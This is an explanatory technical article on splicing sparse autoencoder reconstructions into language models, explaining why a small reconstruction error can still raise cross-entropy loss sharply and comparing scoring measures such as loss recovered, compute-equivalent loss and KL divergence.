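# Replacing a language model's activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions: why small reconstruction error can still mean a large loss increase

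## What a sparse autoencoder does to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation vector by adding up a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, so that a vector of several thousand unlabelled numbers becomes a short description, such as "French text, inside a quotation". SAEs are a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

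An SAE's reconstruction only approximates the original activation. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse, often by much more than the size of the error would suggest. An explanation of the model based on the reconstruction may therefore describe a different, worse model.

### The model and its predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this over a large amount of text, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For example, the loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 3.0 nats if the model gave it one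 in twenty.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss in nats. A loss of 3.0 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An extra 0.1 nats of loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the starting loss.

The language models discussed here are transformers, and this description follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, which passes through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last block, an unembedding matrix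 turns the stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

All communication between layers goes through the residual stream, so an error that enters it halfway up the model is part of the input to every later layer. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream's coordinates also have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would produce a model that behaves identically. The value of a single coordinate is therefore unlikely to be informative.

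Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream or on the output of a single attention or MLP layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to attention after others had applied it to MLP layers and the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then released SAEs for all three sites at every layer of Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models (*Gemma Scope*, 2024).

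### Why look for a sparse code

MLP neurons, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, are arguably natural units, but early attempts to interpret them one by one often failed. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

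One explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The network can therefore fit many more than *n* features if each has its own direction and the directions overlap only slightly. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference is low if features are sparse, i.e. if any given input involves only a few of them.

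In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a model to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and to read them back through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were active most of the time, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

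The opposite pairs also show why recovering the features requires a nonlinear readout. When one feature lies on the positive half of a line and another on the negative half, two ReLUs, one facing each way, recover both features except on the rare inputs where both are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained in this setting, however sparse the features are.

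Superposition in this form also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature is a direction and an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. If this is right and features are sparse, every activation is a sum of a few vectors from a large unknown set, which an SAE is meant to find.

Both assumptions are open to doubt in real models. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Some features seem not to be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe work in which days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, and editing those subspaces changed the model's answers. A circle can also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed together, so whether these features are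 truly two-dimensional is contested. An SAE returns a sum of directions even when the assumptions fail, with no indication that they have.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation **x** with *n* dimensions, an SAE computes a vector **f** of *M* latent values, with *M* much larger than *n*, and from it an approximation **x̂**:

**f** = σ(E**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = D**f** + **c**

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. E and D are learned matrices, **b** and **c** are learned bias vectors, and σ is an activation function that leaves most entries of **f** at zero and the others positive. Column *i* of D is a direction **d***ᵢ*, so the decoder adds **c** and the terms *fᵢ***d***ᵢ*, nearly all of which are zero. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model is thought to represent. This distinction is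 sensible because the two are not guaranteed to match.

The dictionaries can be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. These SAEs have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time.

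Training adjusts the matrices and biases by gradient descent, over billions of tokens' worth of stored activations, to make this loss small:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ*S*(**f**)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, *S* measures how far **f** is from sparse, and the coefficient λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Without the second term, a network this wide could copy its input, which would reveal nothing about the activation's structure. Neither term depends on the layers after **x**.

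Ideally, *S* would be the number of active latents. But that number changes in whole steps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. SAE designs differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

- The early designs use a ReLU as σ and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. This has a usable slope and pushes weak latents to exactly zero. The columns of D must keep length one during training; otherwise the SAE could halve every latent value, double every column, and cut the penalty without changing anything that matters.
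- TopK keeps the *K* largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the loss is squared error alone.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is the count of active latents itself, and training estimates how the *average* loss would respond to a small shift in the threshold, using the values that happen to fall close to it.

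The L1 penalty makes latent values too small because it penalises their size as well as their presence, an effect called shrinkage. Take one latent whose direction overlaps with no other, and suppose the value that would reconstruct its part of the activation perfectly is *g*. Training chooses the value *a* that minimises (*g* − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is *a* = *g* − λ/2, so the latent, when active, is too small by λ/2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs produce reconstructions that are systematically too short, and more so as λ rises. Their "gated" design removed this overall bias by penalising only the decision whether a latent is active, not the estimate of its size. The problem goes beyond overall scale, though. According to Shi and colleagues, correcting the sizes accounts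 for only a small part of the gated design's gain in accuracy, and most of the gain accompanies better directions.

Thresholds help for a related reason, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a toy model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the input to a latent's activation function is 4 when its feature is present and 0.6 when it is absent. A plain ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the latent fires even when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.6 prevents this but also reduces the 4 to 3.4. A threshold at 1 prevents it and keeps the 4 intact. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, and consistently better than gated SAEs.

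### Measuring a reconstruction

Three numbers measure how well an SAE meets its own goals of sparsity and accurate reconstruction. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² (some authors also divide by the number of dimensions). MSE is hard to interpret alone because activations differ enormously in scale between layers, so researchers usually divide it by the MSE of always guessing the mean activation. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the mean.

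A small case can be done by hand. Take three dimensions and four latents, with directions

**d**₁ = (1, 0, 0), **d**₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), **d**₃ = (0, −1, 0), **d**₄ = (−0.6, 0, −0.8).

Let the rows of E be these same directions, let every encoder bias be −0.2 and let **c** be zero. The activation is **x** = (2, 3, 3). The encoder takes the dot product of **x** with each direction and subtracts 0.2, which gives 1.8, 4.0, −3.2 and −3.8. The ReLU zeroes the two negative values, so two latents are active, and the reconstruction is

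**x̂** = 1.8**d**₁ + 4.0**d**₂ = (1.8, 2.4, 3.2).

The error vector is **x** − **x̂** = (0.2, 0.6, −0.2), with squared length 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.44. The squared length of **x** is 4 + 9 + 9 = 22. If the activations in the dataset average to zero, and this one is typical in both length and error, the FVU is 0.44/22 = 0.02, so the SAE explains 98% of the variance.

The squared error of 0.44 has two sources. Both active latents are 0.2 too small, which is exactly how much an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 shrinks them, and this contributes 0.08. The other 0.36 comes from a component of **x** with length 0.6 along the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6), which the active latents cannot reconstruct at any strength.

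Suppose a later layer reads the activation along that direction. From **x** it gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6, but from **x̂** it gets 0.8 × 2.4 − 0.6 × 3.2 = 0. The layer loses the entire value it was reading, even though the FVU is still 2%. A layer that reads along **d**₁ would hardly be affected, getting 1.8 instead of 2.

Real models have thousands of dimensions and many layers reading from them, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. But it does show a limitation of the standard loss, squared error, which gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Shi and colleagues point out that these need not be the directions that most affect the model's behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues give the same warning about FVU, which doesn't measure how an error affects the model's loss. A better score also doesn't always mean a better SAE. Gao and colleagues observe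 that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having a latent for each possible vector, but would be of no interest.

People train SAEs to learn what the model computes with **x**, but the training only brings **x̂** close to **x**. Using **x̂** in place of **x** assumes that a vector close to **x** will have nearly the same effect on later layers. One can test this by replacing **x** with **x̂** in the model and measuring the change in loss.

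## How the replacement test is run and scored

Researchers call this replacement splicing. It takes a language model, an SAE trained on one of its layers, and some text, preferably text that played no part in the SAE's training. Neither network's weights change. The steps are:

1. Run the intact model on the text and record, at every position, the probabilities it gives for the next token.
2. Run it on the same text again, but stop at the SAE's layer. There is now one activation vector **x** for each token.
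3. Pass each vector through the encoder and decoder to get **x̂**. The SAE handles each position separately, with no access to the neighbouring ones.
4. Put each **x̂** in the place of its **x**.
5. Run the remaining layers on the reconstructions, all the way to next-token probabilities.
6. Compare these probabilities with the ones from step 1.

The text stays fixed. If the spliced model makes a bad prediction at one position, it still receives the true token at the next, so bad predictions don't compound as they might if the model were writing its own text. But reconstruction errors spread between positions, because attention layers after the splice read from earlier tokens. The prediction after token 100 can depend on all 100 reconstructions. The code can be checked by putting the original **x** back in step 4, which should give exactly the original model's loss.

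The plainest score is the splice cost, the increase in cross-entropy loss:

splice cost = *L*(spliced) − *L*(intact)

The term comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026); other papers call the same quantity delta cross-entropy. Across the paper's nine language models, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions increases loss by about 0.08 to 0.24 nats, which raises perplexity by 8% to 27%. The paper's standard SAE takes its input from the middle of the residual stream, keeps 64 latents active, and has only four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Much larger SAEs would probably increase the loss less.

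### Choices that change the result

The loss increase from a replacement test is hard to interpret without knowing which activations were replaced. When the SAE reconstructs the residual stream, the later layers receive only the reconstruction. When it reconstructs the output of one attention or MLP layer, the rest of the stream is unchanged, so the damage is limited to what that layer would have added. In the discussion under *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), the post that announced the gated design, Arthur Conmy wrote that attention SAEs usually don't affect the loss much, MLP SAEs affect it more, and residual-stream SAEs affect it most.

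The loss increase also varies with depth. Early in 2024 Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 12-block model from 2019. Each SAE had about 25,000 latents and reconstructed the residual stream at the input to one block. The intact model's loss was about 3.3 nats. Splicing in a reconstruction raised it to 3.32 at the first block, to about 3.45 through most of the middle, and to 3.57 at the last. The SAEs explained 99% of the variance at the first block and 91% to 93% at the last two. The loss increase was larger at later blocks even though the SAEs there were less sparse (they used about 12 latents per token at the first block and 71 at the tenth).

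People considered these SAEs good at the time, but inserting one at a single layer raised the loss by 0.27 nats, which is a 31% increase in perplexity. On a different corpus, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has a loss roughly 0.3 nats higher than the 2.8-billion-parameter one. This comparison is only a rough guide, because losses on different corpora aren't strictly comparable.

The first token of a passage needs special care because a bad reconstruction there can affect every later token. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain positions, often the first one, and later tokens attend heavily to those positions. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama 3.1 8B a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance of the activations, but only 3% once the first position is left out. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure is still 99.7% without the first position. A researcher has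 to decide whether to splice the first position or keep its original activation, and whether to count it in the averages. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage to the model by up to 44%.

Context length caused a long disagreement over Bloom's numbers. Bloom trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tested two of them on passages of any length and got much worse results: 5.95 nats instead of 3.33 at the input to the second block, and 4.29 instead of 3.45 at the input to the eighth. Marks reproduced Bloom's results after cutting the passages to 128 tokens.

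Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of the replacement at each token position, using 100,000 tokens of web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. They excluded the first token because its activations are unusually large. The loss increase, the squared error and the number of active latents all stayed reasonable up to position 128, then rose sharply, most of all in the early layers. In the later layers, the loss stayed low until around position 200.

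One possible cause is the way GPT-2 encodes position. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and an SAE trained on 128-token passages has had no training on the vectors for positions 129 onwards. In the discussion under the post, the authors accepted this as the likely explanation at the first layer, where the activation is just the token's embedding plus the position vector. They doubted that it explained much at later layers, where activations are ten times larger and the position vector is a small part of them. SAEs that Marks had trained on short passages for a Pythia model, which handles position differently, showed no such jump. This suggests that GPT-2's position vectors are at least part of the cause.

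Whether splicing does more damage at early or late layers can depend on the text. Anders and Bloom tested the spliced model on two benchmarks. In Lambada, the model has to predict the last word of a short passage. The intact GPT-2 small got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right; splicing at early layers reduced this only slightly, and splicing at late layers reduced it appreciably. In the Children's Book Test, the model has to supply a missing noun after reading twenty sentences of a story, which is much longer than the passages the SAEs were trained on. The intact model got 41.9% right. Splicing at an early layer reduced this to almost zero, while splicing at a late layer preserved about two thirds of it.

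Even within Lambada, average loss didn't fully predict accuracy. Splicing at either of the last two layers gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower at the final layer. On some questions the splice lowered the probability of the right word but still corrected a wrong answer, because it lowered the probability of the model's original answer even more. Anders and Bloom argue that SAEs should be tested on established benchmarks as well as random web text, which seems right given how much the average over web text missed here.

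### Loss recovered

Most papers rescale the splice cost into a percentage called loss recovered. For this they need a third loss, from a model whose activation at that site they have ablated, i.e. replaced with something that carries no information about the text:

loss recovered = (*L*(ablated) − *L*(spliced)) / (*L*(ablated) − *L*(intact))

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than ablating the activation scores 0%. The score therefore depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the average activation over a dataset, as in *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models.

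Using zero ablation of the residual stream as the baseline makes almost any SAE look good. Suppose the loss is 2 nats for the intact model, 3 for the spliced model and 13 for the zero-ablated one. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%. But the spliced model is much worse than the original, with a perplexity of 20 instead of 7.4.

The 13-nat loss from zero ablation is a poor zero point because it is considerably worse than random guessing. A model that gave all of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8 nats, and would score 20% on this scale. Zeroing the stream halfway through the model erases everything the model has computed about the text and gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. If mean ablation were the zero point instead and gave a loss of, say, 8 nats, the same SAE would recover 83%.

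Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's SAE paper, raised this problem in a comment on the post by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which used the zero baseline. In Gao's experiments, zero ablation completely destroyed the loss, so it was unclear what recovering 90% meant. Gao wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, though it "only explains a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities".

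Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, agreed that the baseline was "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Conmy also disliked the baseline. The team had used it mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and because mean ablation requires explaining which text the mean is taken over. Nanda also pointed out that the choice of baseline didn't affect the paper's argument, because the paper compared gated with ordinary SAEs. For two SAEs at the same site of the same model, changing the baseline rescales the scores but doesn't change their order. Conmy added that a revised version would give the raw losses so that readers could rescale them.

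Nanda's defence covers comparisons at one site, but not comparisons between sites or judgements of how good an SAE is. Suppose ablating one attention layer's output raises the loss from 2.00 to only 2.05, and splicing raises it to 2.01. The SAE recovers 80%. A residual-stream SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, against a zero-ablated loss of 13, recovers 98%, although its loss increase is twenty times as large. Calculating that increase from the percentage requires multiplying the unrecovered share by *L*(ablated) − *L*(intact), and papers don't always print those two losses.

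The zero baseline is still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports 98.3% of the loss recovered for a standard SAE at layer 12 of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The error vector was on average 49% as long as the activation, so the squared error was roughly a quarter of the activation's squared length. Scores can also fall below zero, as they did at one layer of the smallest Pythia model, where the standard SAE raised the loss more than zeroing the activation did.

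### Compute-equivalent loss

In that thread, Gao suggested asking how much less compute it would take to train a model as good as the spliced one. Loss falls fairly predictably as training compute grows, so one can estimate the compute needed to reach the spliced model's loss and divide it by the compute used to train the original model.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. This raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation, which they reported in a footnote "for completeness". They used passages of only 64 tokens, so neither figure measures how well the SAE would do on long documents.

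A little algebra shows how 98% and 10% can describe the same SAE. Scaling laws usually take the form *L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*^(−α), where *C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *A* and α are constants fitted to a family of models. Let *C*′ be the compute that gives the spliced model's loss. Subtracting *E* from each loss and dividing one by the other removes *A*, which leaves

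*C*′/*C* = [(*L*(intact) − *E*) / (*L*(spliced) − *E*)]^(1/α)

With a typical α of 0.15, the exponent 1/α is 6.7, so a small change in the ratio changes the result a lot. The table uses invented losses, with *E* = 1.5 and a zero-ablated loss of 13.

| Intact loss | Spliced loss | Splice cost | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 98.2% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 90.9% | 0.07% |
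| 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 98.0% | 43% |

The first row happens to be close to the GPT-4 figures, though GPT-4's actual losses may be quite different. In the second row, the SAE recovers 91% of the loss, but the spliced model is only as good as one trained with a thousandth of the compute. Splicing raises the loss by the same amount in the first and third rows, but this is equivalent to losing a much larger share of the training compute for the stronger model, because the last few tenths of a nat take the most compute to gain. The same loss increase therefore becomes more serious as language models improve.

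Nanda liked the idea but doubted that anyone could fit the scaling laws precisely enough. The result is indeed sensitive to the fit. If *E* in the first row were 1.7 instead of 1.5, the answer would be 3% instead of 11%. Conmy objected that the score takes a lot of compute, because it requires facts about smaller models as well as the SAE, and that it doesn't carry over well from one site to another. Gao replied that the smaller models take little compute compared with the large one and that many model families already include them. Gao also said that any score based on reconstruction has the problem with sites, since different parts of a model hold information of different importance. Conmy then dropped the objection about sites, because one could rescale compute-equivalent loss against a baseline just as one rescales ordinary loss.

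The site still matters when reading a published score, because deleting the activations doesn't always give a score of zero. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tested a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. It replaced the transcoder's latent values with values that a language model had guessed from written descriptions of the latents. With every latent replaced, the loss matched that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 10% to 15% of the full corpus. Deleting the MLP layer's output gave a similar loss, so a score of 10% to 15% meant that the replacement was about as good as deletion. Deleting GPT-4's residual stream ruins the model, so a score of 10% there is well above what deletion would give.

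Using checkpoints also somewhat overestimates the compute needed to reach a given loss, because a smaller model trained to completion would usually get there with less compute than a half-trained large one.

Few compute-equivalent figures have appeared since 2024. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note that people rarely report the measure. They report about 82% for their own method and compare it with OpenAI's 10%. Their method splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter on any one input, and does not use an SAE. The two numbers are hard to compare because Bushnaq and colleagues worked on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and a weak model loses less compute than a strong one for the same increase in loss, as the third row of the table illustrates.

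### KL divergence

All the scores so far start from the loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution. If the intact model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), and the spliced model gives it *q*(*v*), the divergence at that position is

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)),

summed over the vocabulary and then averaged over positions. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

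The splice cost at a position can be zero even when the model's predictions have changed. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the intact model might assign probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the spliced model (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the first token comes next, the loss is ln 2 in both cases, so the splice cost is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln ¼ = 0.3 ln 4, or 0.42 nats. Top-1 agreement, the share of positions where the most probable token stays the same, is also unaffected, because the first token is still the most probable. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a transformer trained on disease histories, reports top-1 agreement alongside a measure of how far the predictions moved.

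The loss increase at a single position can overstate the average, however. Suppose the same context came up many times and the next token followed the intact model's probabilities. The first token would appear half the time and leave the loss unchanged. The second would appear 40% of the time and raise the loss by ln 4 (about 1.39 nats), and the third would appear 10% of the time and lower it by ln 4. The average increase is 0.3 ln 4, which is exactly the KL divergence.

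On text sampled from the model's full distribution, the expected loss increase equals the average KL divergence. Let *p* and *q* be the model's next-token distributions before and after the replacement. At a position where token *v* comes next, the loss increases by −ln *q*(*v*) + ln *p*(*v*), which is ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)). If *v* is drawn from *p*, the expected increase is Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), which is the definition of KL(*p*‖*q*).

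Real text follows some other distribution, *r*, so the expected loss increase is Σ *r*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)). The gap between this and the KL divergence depends on how far the model's predictions are from *r*. The loss increase can even be negative. Suppose that one token follows 70% of the time and another 30%, and that the intact model overconfidently gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If splicing shifts these to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss improves by 0.15 nats on average, while the KL divergence is 0.12. An SAE can therefore score well on loss by improving the model's predictions, which is no evidence that it reproduces what the model does.

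Two reconstructions can have almost the same KL divergence but very different loss increases. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) fits one sparse dictionary to several models at once and reports both scores for each model when its activations are replaced with the reconstructions. The KL divergence was 0.44 nats for OLMo 2 and 0.43 for Mistral, but the loss rose by 0.09 for OLMo 2 and by three times as much, 0.27, for Mistral. All these models had been instruction-tuned, or trained to respond as assistants. This may have caused the gap between the two scores by moving the models' predictions away from the statistics of ordinary text.

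The change in loss and the KL divergence between the spliced and intact models are different scores, though they are easy to confuse. Cross-entropy reduces to −ln *q*(*v*) because, in the text, the true next token has probability one and every other token has probability zero. The KL divergence between the two models instead weights each token by the intact model's probability for it, which is almost never one. In the discussion under the Anders and Bloom post, a reader asked whether the two scores were the same, and commenters concluded that they were because they used the text's probabilities in place of the intact model's.

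One reason to prefer KL is that a faithful reconstruction should preserve all of the model's predictions, including those for tokens that didn't come next. KL is also less noisy on a small sample because it uses the whole vocabulary at every position, and gains at one position can't cancel losses at another.

One argument for scoring by loss instead of KL is that some differences between distributions aren't worth explaining. If the intact model gives the right token a much higher probability than the spliced model does, the SAE has very likely lost something the model had learned. If the two models differ only in how they divide a little probability among wrong tokens, the difference may be noise, and an SAE that ignores it may be just as good an explanation. This argument is reasonable for small shifts among unlikely tokens, but it is less convincing when the model is confidently wrong.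 Researchers often want to explain confident mistakes, and a splice that replaced one with a different mistake could leave the loss unchanged. Both KL and the increase in loss are also hard to compare across models, because the same number of nats may mean more lost structure in a strong model than in a weak one.

In some comparisons, squared error would be nearly as good a score as KL divergence or the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents and varied only the SAE's width, both of these measures closely followed a power law in the squared error. The relationship held only within one kind of SAE. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs gave a lower loss after splicing than SAEs with other activation functions. The relationship also broke down when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active latents after training.

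## How a small squared error becomes a large change in output

Two reconstructions with the same squared error can change the model's output by very different amounts, because later layers are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. For small errors, a single matrix gives the size of the change for every direction.

### The cost of a small error

Let **e** = **x** − **x̂** be the SAE error at one position, and consider the model's prediction at that position. Splicing changes the logit of each token *v* by some amount δ(*v*), and the softmax turns the original probability *p*(*v*) into

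*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) exp(δ(*v*)) / Σ *p*(*u*) exp(δ(*u*)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(*p*‖*q*) = ln Σ *p*(*u*) exp(δ(*u*)) − Σ *p*(*u*) δ(*u*).

This is still exact. The last sum is the average of δ under the model's own probabilities. When the logit changes are small, the first term is that same average plus half the variance of δ, plus terms of third order and above. The averages cancel, which leaves

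KL ≈ ½ Var(δ).

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the same result to study steering, the practice of adding vectors to activations to change a model's behaviour. It makes sense that the variance matters, because raising every logit by the same amount changes no probabilities, and a small change to the logit of a very unlikely token makes almost no difference.

The last step goes from the logits back to the activation. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of slopes that gives how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of **x**. A small error changes the logits by about −J**e**. Let S = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ, the covariance matrix of the output distribution, so that the variance of δ is δᵀSδ. Then

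KL ≈ ½ **e**ᵀF**e**, where F = JᵀSJ.

F is the Fisher information matrix of the model's predictions with respect to the activations at the SAE's layer. There is no first-order term, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the error is zero. Doubling a small error therefore roughly quadruples the KL divergence. In a full splice, errors at earlier positions also affect the prediction, so **e** has to include them and F has to cover the same positions.

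Mean squared error would be the right measure of the change in output if F were a multiple of the identity matrix. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) express the approximate change as half the mean squared error multiplied by the output's average sensitivity in the directions of the errors. SAE training reduces the mean squared error without taking this sensitivity into account.

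A model with four tokens, all equally likely, and a two-dimensional activation makes the point with numbers. Suppose an error (*e*₁, *e*₂) changes the four logits by 10*e*₁ + *e*₂, 10*e*₁ − *e*₂, −10*e*₁ + *e*₂ and −10*e*₁ − *e*₂. These changes average zero, and their squares average 100*e*₁² + *e*₂². The sensitivity is therefore 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Now compare two errors, each with a squared length of 0.04:

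- The error (0.2, 0) costs ½ × 100 × 0.04 = 2 nats.
- The error (0, 0.2) costs ½ × 1 × 0.04 = 0.02 nats.

An SAE could easily make the error that increases the loss more. Suppose the activations have a variance of 0.04 along the first axis and 4 along the second. An SAE that ignores the first axis and reconstructs the second perfectly has a mean squared error of 0.04 and a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.04/4.04, or about 1%. Under the approximation, this error still increases the loss by an average of 2 nats.

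### Where the approximation fails

A divergence of 2 nats is large enough that the quadratic approximation is inaccurate. In the four-token model, the exact divergence is ln cosh(10*e*₁) + ln cosh(*e*₂), where cosh *t* is the average of exp(*t*) and exp(−*t*). An error of 0.2 in *e*₂ alone produces a divergence of 0.0199 nats, close to the predicted 0.02, but the same error in *e*₁ alone produces 1.33 nats instead of the predicted 2. For larger errors, the divergence grows roughly linearly with the error rather than quadratically.

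The variance approximation can also be far too low. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and a rival 0.01, and an error raises the rival's logit by 5. The approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.12 nats, but the true value is 0.86 nats because the rival has become the more likely token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes that neither the approximation nor the true value is an upper bound on the other.

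Both of these failures come from the softmax. The layers between the splice and the output cause another, because J contains only the slopes at **x**. Experiments with random perturbations suggest that there are flat regions where the output barely changes until an error passes a certain size. If **x** is in such a region, F can be tiny even though a slightly larger error would change the output a lot.

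The formula predicts divergence accurately when the changes to activations are small. Picozzi (2026) tested this in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* by making small changes to activations in eleven models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

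SAE errors often fall outside that range. In Mendoza-Smith's test on Qwen2.5, the error was about half as long as the activation. Bernas and colleagues prove that the gap between the true effect and the quadratic estimate is at most proportional to the cube of the error's length, provided the third derivatives are bounded, but this guarantees little when errors are so long. F is therefore more useful for explaining why equal squared errors can have unequal effects than for predicting the effect of splicing in a particular SAE.

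### How unequal the directions are in real models

Real models are much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Picozzi found that near the output, sensitivity falls roughly in inverse proportion to a direction's rank, from the 2nd most sensitive direction to about the 80th. The 80th direction would therefore matter about one fortieth as much as the 2nd. One reason, given in *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is that the model assigns substantial probability to only a few tokens at a time, so only a few kinds of change to the final activation can noticeably alter its prediction. The layers between the splice and the output also stretch some directions and shrink others.

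Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, measured the effect of direction by adding random vectors to the outputs of MLP layers. The length of the added vector was only weakly correlated with the change in loss. Vectors in different directions could differ in effect by up to a thousand times.

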